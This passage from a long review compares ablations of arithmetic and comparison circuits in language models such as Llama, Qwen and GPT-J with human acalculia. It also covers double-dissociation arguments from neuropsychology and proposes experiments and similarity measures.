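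The important heads in the Qwen models may also pass on the result of a comparison rather than compute it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hindupur and colleagues found the result at the position of the second number by layer 15. The top head that Bhardia and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B is in layer 18 and acts at the end of the prompt. Patching that head would have a large effect whether it computed the result or only passed it on. Ablating such a head could make the model fail at comparison even though it had already computed which number was larger.

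### Weber's law and rough comparison

According to Weber's law, people can tell two quantities apart when the difference exceeds a certain proportion of their size. Telling 50 from 60 should therefore be about as hard as telling 100 from 120.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for this pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In the second half of both models, the distances between internal states fitted a logarithmic scale better than a linear one. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200.

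Cacioli then asked the models to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger number was 1.05 times the smaller to 89.2% when it was three times the smaller. The estimated threshold was a 20% difference, within the usual human range of 10% to 25%, but the estimate was very uncertain. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers.

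A model that encodes numbers in order of size may still fail to use that encoding in some tests. When Mistral chose between answers labelled A and B, it scored only 50% on pairs written in ordinary digits because it favoured one position. Both models scored above 97% on the digit prompts in a separate patching experiment, so the answer format probably caused the failure. A poorly designed test could likewise make an ablated model appear to have a deficit it doesn't have.

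Cacioli tested whether the size code affects comparison by shifting activations along a direction that predicted the logarithm of a number. In layer 5 of Llama, this had 4.07 times the effect of shifting them along a random direction, but changed the probability of an answer by an average of only 2.8 percentage points. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was 1.22 times that of a random shift.

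Late layers may still play a causal role despite the result from layer 23. Cacioli changed only one direction, and those layers may use another direction or a more complicated code. The direction is also uncertain, because Cacioli found it using only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The experiment was an exploratory follow-up to a planned test that failed because its digit prompts were too easy for the models.

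Comparison may also depend on several rough cues. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tested seven models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy fell sharply when the quantities were nearly equal. In Qwen3-4B-Base, two cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76% of the variation in the model's preferences on these close comparisons, while the true ratio of the quantities explained only 2%.

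An ablation could therefore remove one cue and leave others that are enough for easy questions. A model might correctly say that 3 km is longer than 2 cm but fail when the larger number has the smaller unit. A study that tested only easy pairs would miss this deficit.

### Predictions for 36 and 59, and for 58 and 59

Removing the features with periods 2, 5 and 10, which encode the last digit, may leave a model unable to add 36 and 59 exactly. If comparison uses a separate direction that encodes size, the model should still identify 59 as the larger number. It may have more trouble comparing 58 and 59, because their sizes are so similar.

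A simple model shows how large this difference could be. Suppose the size code is logarithmic and random noise affects each comparison. The probability of correctly choosing the larger number $b$ over the smaller number $a$ is then

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(b/a)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the model is right 75% of the time when the numbers differ by 20%, then $\sigma$ is about 0.27. It would be right 97% of the time for 36 and 59 but only 53% for 58 and 59, which is little better than guessing.

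The table gives predictions for different ablations, not experimental results.

| Features removed | Adding 36 and 59 | Comparing 36 and 59 | Comparing 58 and 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods 2, 5 and 10 | Near misses, such as 94 | Mostly correct | Near chance if the size code is imprecise |
| Linear size direction | Mostly correct | Impaired, unless period 100 provides the size | Uncertain |
| Linear size direction and period 100 | Last digit often correct, size often wrong | Near chance | Uncertain |

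The predictions for addition in the second row come from GPT-J, where the circles alone had almost as much effect as the full helix. The outcome for 58 and 59 is uncertain because the last digits could still give the answer. To use them, the model would have to detect that the tens digits are equal and rank 9 above 8. The circle does not provide that order by itself, since 9 is as close to 0 as it is to 8.

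*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the idea that comparison and addition use different codes. The researchers added artificial tasks to the training data of OLMo models, using 100 arbitrary tokens in place of numbers. On the comparison task, the models learned to arrange the tokens in order along a single direction. On modular addition, in which totals wrap around as on a clock, they learned Fourier features, which represent the tokens as points on circles. But a circular code especially suits a task that wraps around, and the researchers did not ablate either code to see whether the other task survived.

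The positions of comparison and addition in Llama's layers also suggest that comparison could survive. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Bhardia and colleagues could detect the answer to a comparison by layer 13. The addition neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied in Llama 3 8B are in the last 16 of its 32 layers, and the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are in layer 18. Removing these neurons might therefore leave the comparison itself intact, although it could still prevent the model from using the result.

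### Why comparison might fail too

The strongest evidence about periodic features in addition comes from GPT-J, GPT-2-XL and Llama-3.1-8B, while the most detailed account of magnitude comparison comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A component that serves only addition in one model might serve both tasks in another. Even the three Llama models in the argument about layers differ from one another.

Addition and comparison also both depend on reading the input numbers. If an ablation damages how early layers read 36, the model will have trouble both adding it to 59 and comparing the two. Removing the whole helix from a number's vector could have this effect. An attention head that copies numbers to later positions could also serve both tasks.

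Removing the period-100 wave alone could affect comparison, because it carries information about size. For numbers from 0 to 99, the correlation between a number and its sine coordinate is −0.78 with period 100 but only −0.08 with period 10. The period-100 sine is 0.77 for 36 and −0.54 for 59, so this one coordinate is enough to tell them apart. A search for the model's size direction might therefore pick up part of the period-100 feature. Removing only periods 2, 5 and 10 is a cleaner test of whether comparison can survive without exact addition.

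### The missing experiment

Llama-3.1-8B is a good model for a first test because *Arithmetic in the Wild* has already identified 28 addition neurons in it. A researcher could ablate all 28, then only the short-period ones, and then only the long-period ones. After each ablation, the model would add and compare the same pairs of numbers. Li and Subramani's matched random ablations, applied to the same layer, would be the control.

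The comparison questions should include both close and distant pairs. They should also separate the effect of distance from the effect of sharing a tens digit:

| Difference | Same tens digit | Different tens digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 and 59 | 59 and 60 |
| 8 | 51 and 59 | 52 and 60 |
| 23 | not possible | 36 and 59 |

If the damaged model can compare 59 and 60 but not 58 and 59, it probably needs the last digit when the tens digits are equal. If it fails on both pairs but can compare 51 and 59, its remaining representation of size is probably too imprecise to distinguish very close numbers.

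The researcher should present each pair in both orders and ask for the smaller number in half the questions. Otherwise, a model that always chose the second number could appear able to compare magnitudes. With 400 questions per condition, the standard error of accuracy near chance is about 2.5 percentage points. The researcher should also measure how strongly the model favors the correct answer over the wrong one, because the intact model's accuracy may be near the maximum.

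If addition collapsed while comparison accuracy fell no more than after random ablation, even for numbers close together, that would suggest that the ablation had spared comparison. If the model could still compare only numbers that were far apart, it would have kept a rough sense of size but not the full ability to compare numbers. It would be evidence against sparing if comparison lost about as much of its above-chance accuracy as addition did, even for numbers far apart.

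The reverse ablation, which would disable comparison and then test arithmetic, would show whether the two abilities doubly dissociate. Researchers would first have to find the directions and neurons that Llama uses for comparison, perhaps by repeating the search that Hindupur and colleagues did in Qwen.

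## Whether language, number words and other sequences are spared

An ablation can make a model give wrong sums without damaging its ability to add, because the model may have lost the ability to understand the question, read the numbers or write the answer. Doctors face the same ambiguity with patients. In 1926, Hans Berger distinguished primary acalculia, in which calculation itself has failed, from secondary acalculia, in which the errors come from another impairment.

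### Failing at sums without losing arithmetic

Ardila and Rosselli divide secondary acalculia into five types. The last column of the table describes what each type might look like in an ablated model.

| Type | What has failed | Possible equivalent in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Aphasic | Language | It fails at ordinary text as well as sums |
| Alexic | Reading | It fails at "47+25=" but can add forty-seven and twenty-five |
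| Agraphic | Writing | Its activations contain the right sum, but it writes a wrong one |
| Dysexecutive | Attention and planning | It solves single sums but not problems with several steps |
| Spatial | Keeping digits in place | It writes 27 instead of 72 |

Changing the format of a problem helps distinguish primary from secondary acalculia. Patients with primary acalculia have trouble with both spoken and written problems. By contrast, Ardila and Rosselli describe a 58-year-old woman with right-hemisphere damage who did spoken arithmetic normally but scored 0 out of 20 on a written test. She neglected the left side of space and could not follow the columns of digits. A clinician who gave her only the written test might have concluded that she had lost all four operations. After eight months of therapy, she could do basic written arithmetic again.

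A language deficit is harder to rule out, because language and calculation are often impaired together. Ardila and Rosselli cite a study of 98 patients with left-hemisphere damage, in which 19 had aphasia without acalculia and only 6 had acalculia without aphasia. In another study, of 51 patients with acalculia, calculation tended to recover along with speech comprehension. Poor comprehension may have caused some of the calculation errors, but the two abilities could also have recovered together because the lesions affected neighbouring areas.

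### Circuits for sums, spelling and grammar

In October 2026, Kisako and colleagues compared a model's circuits for arithmetic with its circuits for language. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, using 500 pairs of prompts for each of ten tasks:

- Three tasks required calculation: expressions in digits, such as 2 * 12 + 3, the same expressions in words, and word problems.
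- Two required only conversion, from digits to words or from words to digits.
- Two concerned structure. The model had to find the part of an expression to calculate first, or the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence.
- Three tested language alone: choosing "is" or "are", choosing "he" or "she", and naming a category, such as flowers for roses.

Their circuits consist of edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component. They scored every edge with attribution patching, using integrated gradients, and kept the top 2.5%. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the edges in the circuits for tasks A and B, the overlap is

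$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}$$

or in words: the edges in both circuits, divided by the edges in either.

They also measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how well one task's circuit can do another task. They ran the model on a prompt from task A and let only the edges in task B's circuit carry that prompt's information. All other edges carried information from a corrupted prompt with a different answer. The score is

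$$F(A,B) = \text{average of } \frac{m_B - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the clean prompt's answer, and $m_B$ is its value when only B's circuit is kept. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted prompt.

The table gives some of the scores for Qwen3-8B. Each row is a circuit and each column is the task it had to perform.

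| Circuit kept | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Digits to words | "Is" or "are" | "He" or "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Digits to words | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| "Is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| "He" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

Notation makes little difference to the arithmetic circuits. On sums written in digits, the circuit found using number words works as well as the one found using digits, and the two circuits share relatively many edges.

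The separation between calculating and spelling out is less clear. The two circuits share few edges, even though the model reads the same expression in both tasks. But the spelling circuit scores 0.48 on sums in digits, 80% of the arithmetic circuit's score. This transfer weakened when Kisako and colleagues reduced each circuit to the fewest edges that scored above 0.85 on its own task. They also identified every circuit using only the first token of the answer. To begin spelling out 2 * 12 + 3, the model needs only the word "two", which requires much less than reading the whole expression.

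The arithmetic circuits recover almost nothing on the grammar tasks. In Qwen3-8B, though, the three circuits for language alone score between 0.23 and 0.29 on sums in digits, which is 38% to 48% of the arithmetic circuit's score. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding range is 5% to 22%. Some of the edges that Qwen3-8B uses for grammar therefore seem to help with arithmetic too, perhaps because they carry information to the final position whatever the task.

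Varley's patients could handle brackets despite severe trouble with grammar, which is evidence against the old idea that arithmetic gets its structure from grammar. The circuit results for the two structural tasks also count against it. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for the structure of expressions scores 0.14 on the structure of sentences, and the circuit for sentences scores 0.18 on expressions, while each scores at least 0.57 on its own task. More surprisingly, the circuit for the structure of expressions scores only 0.24 on the sums themselves. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may compute several parts of an expression at once rather than work through it in order as people do.

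### Why keeping a circuit does not predict an ablation

Cross-task faithfulness shows what a circuit is sufficient for, whereas a patient's lesion removes part of the brain and leaves the rest. Suppose arithmetic needs edges 1 and 2, and grammar needs edges 2 and 3. The arithmetic circuit would score near zero on grammar because it lacks edge 3, but ablating that circuit would also break grammar, because it would remove edge 2. The low scores in the table are therefore compatible with an ablation that destroys both abilities.

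Low overlap between circuits is also weak evidence that language is separate from other abilities. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* compared five models on ten tasks and found little overlap between circuits for grammar and circuits for tasks such as reasoning, but the circuits for different grammar tasks also overlapped little with one another. The study found a boundary only in cross-task faithfulness, where grammar circuits did better on other grammar tasks than on non-grammar tasks.

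Li and Subramani's results also seem to conflict with this finding. They used the same attribution method and found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks were barely specific to a task. The results may differ because the studies counted different things. Two tasks can have different edge circuits even if they use the same components, because they can pass through the same MLP block along different edges. Ablating the whole block cuts all of its edges and would probably harm both tasks. To spare language, a researcher may have to cut individual edges or remove single neurons.

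Han and colleagues' experiment with single neurons is closer to the test needed. Disrupting the neurons for a formal task did little harm to other kinds of task, but the formal tasks included logic and code as well as arithmetic.

### The same sum in symbols, stories and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026) tested whether the same neurons solve an arithmetic problem when it is written in symbols, as a word problem or as a line of Python. It covered all four operations in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The answers were always single tokens, and the researchers studied only the MLP neurons in later layers at the final position.

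They ranked the neurons separately for each of the three formats, using 100 problems that the model had solved, and tested the neurons on 100 others. The overlap between the three rankings peaked at the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as more neurons were included. The most important neurons therefore tend to serve every format, while less important ones are more likely to serve just one.

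The researchers then tested the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B in three ways:

- **Knockout.** They replaced only the shared neurons' activations with averages. The score of the correct answer fell quickly as they removed more of them, and removing as many random neurons had little effect.
- **Keep-only.** They replaced the other neurons in the later layers instead. For addition and subtraction, about 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to come close to the full model's score. Multiplication and division improved more gradually as they kept more neurons.
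- **Transfer.** They found problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction. The rate was 80% to 85% for multiplication. For division it was about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but it varied more when they came from code. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing.

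The knockout result is the one that resembles a lesion, because ablating the shared neurons impairs calculation in every format, as primary acalculia impairs both spoken and written arithmetic. In the keep-only test, the researchers left all the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the neurons are sufficient only if those components have already processed the problem. The researchers also did not test ordinary language, so the ablation may impair the model more generally.

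The paper concludes from the transfer results that failures in one format come from the state of the shared neurons rather than from separate circuits. The evidence for this is weaker than the success rates suggest, because after a successful run these neurons already contain information about the correct answer, and copying their state into the failed run supplies that answer. The transfer shows that the model can write the answer from the same neurons in either format, but not why the failed run didn't compute it.

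Intact models do worse in some notations than in others. Llama-3.2-1B solved 73.3% of multiplications in Python, 48.2% in word problems and only 21.0% in symbols. The largest of the three models also showed a gap, solving 96.9% in Python and 65.3% in word problems. Any claim that an ablation caused a notation-specific deficit must therefore compare the ablated model's score in each format with the intact model's.

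One ablation does seem to produce such a deficit. The reduced network that Mamidanna and colleagues found in Llama models can still do many sums in symbols, but according to the July 2026 paper it fails on word problems and code. The ablation stopped tokens from exchanging information in the early layers, and a word problem probably needs more of this exchange than "47+25=" does. The model resembles a patient with secondary acalculia, who can calculate but cannot work out the calculation from the form in which it is presented.

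Patients' notation deficits also mostly involve reading or hearing numbers. Ardila and Rosselli mention people who can solve problems in their heads but cannot recognise written numerals. ATH had trouble comparing number words because it was hard to interpret long number names. In both people and models, damage that affects only one notation therefore seems more likely to disrupt a step before the calculation than the calculation itself.

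### Deleting mathematics and keeping general knowledge

The most thorough attempt to remove mathematics and spare everything else works on weights, the individual numbers in a model's matrices, rather than on heads or neurons. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, call their method MathNeuro. For each weight $W_{ij}$, they calculate an importance score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

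or in words: importance = size of the weight × overall size of the inputs that it multiplies. They add up this score over 500 mathematics problems and, separately, over 500 questions from a test of reading or general knowledge. They then list the highest-scoring weights in each layer for each kind of text, and set to zero those that are on the mathematics list but not on the other.

The researchers tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the GSM8K word problems. In Llama 3.2 1B, the method selected 1.5% to 1.8% of all weights, spread fairly evenly across the layers. Zeroing these weights eliminated nearly all of the model's ability to solve the problems. Scores on RACE, a reading test, and MMLU, a knowledge test, fell about as much as when the researchers zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights. The other four models gave similar results.

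The second list is needed because when Christ and colleagues zeroed the most important weights for mathematics without excluding those on it, the models lost reading and general knowledge too. Many of the weights that matter for mathematics are therefore also important for other abilities. The method was consistent, since about 95% of the weights it selected were the same for two random samples of at least 100 problems.

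The method protects the weights used for RACE and MMLU, so the models keep their performance on those tests partly by design. The researchers therefore tried eight new tasks. Performance collapsed on the three mathematical tasks but mostly held on the five tests of language and everyday reasoning. One of the five, a dialogue test, is uninformative because every version of the models seemed to be guessing.

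These results are good evidence that mathematics is separable from reading and general knowledge, but weak evidence about arithmetic. Solving a GSM8K problem requires understanding a story, planning several steps and writing them out. After the deletion, Llama 3.2 1B could no longer write a coherent solution. Its deficit could therefore be closer to dysexecutive acalculia than to a loss of addition, and the researchers did not test whether it could still complete "47+25=". RACE and MMLU only require choosing between given answers, so they are less sensitive to trouble with writing long solutions. The researchers tried eight cut-offs for the lists and reported the one with the best result, which probably exaggerates the separation.

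Shomali, Victor and colleagues, in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, found that the parameters associated with mathematics overlap only partly between languages, mostly in the middle layers. Deleting the weights found with English problems might therefore leave some mathematical ability in another language, which an English-only test would miss.

### Removing language first

The reverse experiment would be to ablate language and then test arithmetic. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did the first half in *The LLM Language Network*. They borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas, gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. A unit is a single entry of the residual stream after one layer, so Llama-3-8B has 131,072 of them.

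In ten models, ablating 0.125% of the units markedly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while ablating random units made little difference. With 1% ablated, Mistral-7B could no longer complete "The quick brown fox" and repeated the word "fool" instead, but it still finished the sentence when the 1% was chosen at random.

The same language units responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, as the brain's language areas do. This suggests that a model without these units might still do sums, like Varley's patients. But AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that the ablated models cannot understand any sentence and so cannot perform any task presented in words. That would be the most extreme form of aphasic acalculia, and it would affect every other ability too.

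Their argument does not cover a bare sum such as "47+25=", which contains no sentence to understand. They report no test of such sums after the ablation, so the models could have kept some undetected ability to do arithmetic. Word problems are a poor test of whether a damaged model can calculate, because a model that still can may fail them for other reasons. A written test was misleading for the woman with neglect in the same way.

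AlKhamissi and colleagues also searched ten instruction-tuned models for units that respond more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic. If such units support demanding reasoning, ablating them should impair performance more on harder mathematics questions, but this happened clearly in only three of the models. Even in those three, ablating the units would be a poor candidate for a primary calculation deficit, because the contrast between hard and easy sums selects for effort rather than for calculation.

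### Months and other ordered series

Number words are part of language, but people also learn them by heart as a series, like the months. An early study, *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023), tested whether models use the same components to continue sequences of digits (1, 2, 3), number words ("one, two, three") and months.

In GPT-2 small, several heads were important for continuing numerals, number words and months. Removing head 4.4, which detects neighbouring members of a series, reduced the correct answer's lead by 33% for numerals, 34% for number words and 73% for months. Head 9.1 promotes the next member of a series. Given a number, it usually promotes the number that follows, but given "August" it promotes "eighth" and "ninth". This fits the later finding that Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8 when it counts months.

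Lan and colleagues then studied Llama-2-7B. For each series, they found a set of about 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024 heads, zeroed the whole set, and tested the model on series and two-digit arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of 50 prompts that the ablated model got wrong.

| Task | Numeral heads zeroed | Number-word heads zeroed | Month heads zeroed | 100 random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
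| Series that rise by 1 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 3 |
| Series that rise by 2 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 7.7 |
| Addition | 98 | 100 | 100 | 32.8 |
| Subtraction | 96 | 92 | 94 | 20 |

Ablating the heads that the researchers had found using the months destroyed addition completely. This suggests that arithmetic and ordered series share components, but the ablations were very large. Only 16 heads belonged to all three sets, yet removing each set did almost the same damage. The same would happen if removing any 80 or so important heads broke the model in general. The random heads were probably less important on average, and the researchers did not test ordinary language.

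A smaller ablation is more informative. Zeroing only three heads that mattered for all the series made the model fail 37% of questions such as which month it will be some months after April, compared with 13% for three random heads. On questions about dates, the failure rates were 24% and 9%. Many of the wrong answers had the right month and were only a few days off. These tests used only 43 month questions and 41 date questions, all of which the intact model had answered correctly.

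In Llama-2-7B, zeroing the attention heads for number words or months destroyed performance on both those sequences and subtraction. The more recent ablation of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which impaired performance on sums and on questions about months and weekdays, is better evidence that arithmetic and calendar tasks share components. Neither experiment reproduces the deficit of the patient BOO, whose lesion disrupted familiar word sequences but largely spared her subtraction.

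## Judging the likeness between ablated models and patients

Removing head 13.9 from GPT-J impairs subtraction but spares multiplication, a pattern that resembles the deficit of the patient MAR. The model and the human brain may both process the two operations separately, or the scores may be similar for unrelated reasons. To decide between these explanations, a researcher has to know what can be inferred from a dissociation and how to measure the similarity of two patterns of failure.

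### Shallice's case for separate systems

In a 1988 book, the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice argued for inferring separate systems from double dissociations. If two tasks depend on separate systems, damage to either system can leave the other working, so we should expect double dissociations, whereas damage to a single system that both tasks depend on should normally affect both.

As Davies explains, Shallice distinguished two patterns that researchers had both called double dissociations. In the weaker one, each patient is better at a different task. The stronger one compares the patients with each other, and requires each of them to outperform the other on one task. These invented scores meet only the weaker standard:

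| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| Patient with severe damage | 5 | 20 |

A single shared capacity could produce these scores if performance on task 1 barely changes under mild damage and then drops sharply, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. Schmidt and Biafora prove that a single capacity could not produce the stronger pattern.

The patients BRI and LEC barely meet the stronger standard. LEC did far better than BRI at multiplication, but BRI was only 2 percentage points better at subtraction. The two ablations of Llama-7B meet the standard easily, with large differences in both addition and division. The double dissociation is therefore clearer in this model than in the two patients, although the model and the patients lost different operations.

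Even a double dissociation does not prove that the systems are separate. Shallice gave the example of two people with blind spots, one 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and the other 15 degrees. Their deficits doubly dissociate, but one continuous map in the visual cortex covers both places. Similarly, if one ablation impaired sums near 150 and another impaired sums near 250, the model could still have a single system whose neurons cover different parts of the number line.

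Two tasks can also share every component but rely on them to different degrees. Suppose addition and division both use components M1 and M2, but addition relies more on M1 and division more on M2. Partial damage to M1 would mainly impair addition, and partial damage to M2 would mainly impair division.

### Plaut's network and the replies

Plaut (1995) showed in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* that unequal reliance of this kind can arise through learning. He used a network that he and Shallice had built earlier to model deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people may read "forest" as "tree". The network converts a word's letters into features of its meaning, and those features into sounds. A group of "clean-up" units exchanges activity with the meaning units and corrects small errors.

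Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a network that learned 40 words, of which the concrete ones had more features of meaning than the abstract ones. Cutting connections from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. Two patients show a similar contrast. CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

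The network had no separate components for concrete and abstract words. The clean-up units helped more with concrete words because those words had more features, and abstract words depended more on the direct route from the letters.

In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) repeated the test in a simpler network. It had only letter units and meaning units, with one set of connections between the two groups and another among the meaning units. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and randomly cut 10% to 80% of the connections in one set at a time.

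When they cut connections between letters and meaning, most of these 100 simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. Damage to a single set of connections therefore produced both deficits. However, they counted any difference between the two kinds of word, no matter how small, and reported no significance test. Cutting connections among the meaning units almost always impaired performance on concrete words more than on abstract ones.

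*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) offers a statistical explanation for such cases. If random damage to one system gives a bell curve of results, a researcher who examines enough cases will find some at both extremes. Publishing only those cases would make the one system look like separate systems.

Bullinaria replies that many double dissociations in simulations occur only because the networks are too small. A unit's output is the result of many positive and negative contributions. If these are 5, −4 and 1, the total is 2, and removing the first changes it to −3. A connection that contributes this much can decide an answer almost alone, so it effectively acts as a module. In Bullinaria's simulations, such large contributions were common with 30 hidden units (units between input and output) and rare with 100. The double dissociations usually disappeared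 in sufficiently large networks, leaving only a tendency for some items to be more robust than others.

Bullinaria also argues that the dispute over Plaut's result is partly about the word "module", since the two damaged sites do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. But Bullinaria found an exception to the rule about large networks. One network learned regular items, which followed a consistent rule, and irregular items, which appeared about 30 times as often. Light damage mainly impaired the regular items, and heavy damage mainly impaired the irregular ones. Bullinaria found a double dissociation by comparing suitable amounts of unit removal and connection removal.

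Other researchers defend a more modest use of patient data. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) argue that such data can still constrain theories in which the boundaries between modules are blurred. Chater rejects double dissociation as a general method for discovering cognitive structure, but accepts that even a single dissociation can challenge a particular model. For example, some people with phonological dyslexia can read familiar words but not invented ones, a pattern that is hard to explain with certain networks.

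### When the researcher chooses the damage

The bell-curve objection applies to any search through many ablations, including Yu and Ananiadou's search through 1,024 heads. But researchers can repeat an ablation exactly, which they cannot do with a patient's lesion, and test it on new problems. The effect of ablating the two heads in Llama-7B held for longer and shorter numbers. This does not show whether another model trained in the same way would develop similar heads.

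Bullinaria's objection to small networks matters less for language models. When a network simulates the brain, a unit that contributes too much of the answer is an artefact, because no single neuron is thought to do so. But here the language model is itself the system under study, so an attention head that contributes much of the answer is a real feature of that system. Finding such a head doesn't imply that larger models or brains must also have a component like it.

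Researchers can largely avoid Bullinaria's exception by using the same type of ablation in both conditions and varying its strength. They also need to compare problems that were about equally common in the training data. Bullinaria discusses a simulation of English past tenses in which damage impaired regular verbs more than irregular ones, apparently because the network had been trained on the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. An ablation may likewise spare small sums and round numbers because they are common in text.

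Plaut's objection still applies in full. Removing a head may impair addition more than division even if both use it, so the scores support the claim that addition relies on the head more, but not that the head is an addition module. Tracing what the head reads and writes can help test whether it is one, as can removing its output gradually.

The psychologist Saul Sternberg proposes a test that suits experiments better than studies of patients. Two processes are separate if researchers can change each without changing the other. The test applies to processes within a task rather than to whole tasks. The results from the frequency filters in GPT-2-XL come close to meeting it, because one filter mainly disrupted the last digit of a sum and the other mainly disrupted its approximate size.

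### Scoring the profile across tasks

Suppose a patient and two ablated models have kept these percentages of their normal accuracy, corrected for guessing. The numbers are invented.

| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Comparison | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 90 | 95 | 40 | 35 | 100 | 72 |
| Model A | 80 | 85 | 50 | 45 | 100 | 72 |
| Model B | 45 | 50 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 72 |

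The means are identical, but only model A has lost the same operations as the patient. If $p_i$ and $m_i$ are the patient's and model's scores on task $i$, $\bar p$ and $\bar m$ are their means, and $n$ is the number of tasks, two useful measures are

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2\,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-m_i)^2}$$

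The correlation $r$ compares the shapes of the profiles, and the distance $d$ is a typical difference between their scores. Model A has a correlation of 0.98 with the patient and a distance of 9 points. Model B has a correlation of −0.42 and a distance of 41 points.

Researchers need both measures because a third model with scores between 68 and 75 could correlate perfectly with the patient and yet have hardly any selective deficit. Its distance of about 26 points from the patient would show the difference. Cosine similarity, another common measure, can be misleading if the researcher does not subtract the means first. Without that step, model B scores 0.85 out of 1 because all the accuracies are positive.

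The same calculation is possible for the patient ATH and GPT-J without head 15.6, using the four operations and dividing each score by that of healthy people or the intact model. The correlation is 0.74, but with only four tasks, unrelated scores would produce a correlation this high about 13% of the time, assuming that they follow a normal distribution. The distance is 29 points, mainly because ATH lost much more of the ability to multiply and divide than the model did. This is weak evidence of likeness, and a convincing match would require more tasks and a closer fit than matched random ablations produce.

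### Errors, problem size and graded damage

Two systems with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. Christianson and Becker argue that a model of human arithmetic must reproduce at least the usual mix of errors and the problem-size effect, in which people are slower and less accurate with larger numbers. The table shows four wrong answers to 6×7.

| Answer | Type of error | Where similar errors occur |
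|---|---|---|
| 48 | Correct for 6×8 (an operand error) | 66.4% of healthy adults' errors, according to Christianson and Becker |
| 13 | Correct for 6+7 | 60% of BRI's errors in multiplication |
| 43 | Close, but not in the multiplication table | Patients during stimulation of the left parietal lobe |
| 52 | Right last digit, wrong size | Additions by GPT-2-XL without low frequencies in its MLPs |

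A simple measure of similarity is the overlap between the two mixes of errors. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of the patient's and model's errors that are of type $k$, then

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$$

For example, if 60% of a patient's errors are operand errors, 30% are near misses and 10% are other errors, and the ablated model's shares are 10%, 20% and 70%, the overlap is the sum of the smaller share in each category, 10+20+10, or 40%. The researcher should also calculate the overlap between the patient's errors and the intact model's. If that overlap is just as high, the ablation has only made the model's usual mistakes more frequent.

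The problem-size effect also occurs in healthy people, so it needs a similar baseline to show whether damage makes it steeper. The test should include large problems without carrying and small problems with carrying, to separate the effect of size from that of procedure. Instead of response times, it can measure how far the correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong answer, which can show whether the model is closer to failing on large problems.

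A researcher can remove a component's output in steps and record when each task loses half of its accuracy above chance, then compare the order in which abilities fail with the order in a patient whose disease progresses. Patients tested once, at different levels of severity, are a weaker comparison because their lesions also differ in location. A match in the order alone would not be strong evidence, since the model and the patient may both simply lose harder tasks first.

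### Three simulations of aphasia

Researchers have compared ablated models with patients more thoroughly on language than on arithmetic. Three studies from 2026 all used transcripts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without aphasia, but reached different conclusions. Two focused on Broca's aphasia, in which speech is effortful and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense.

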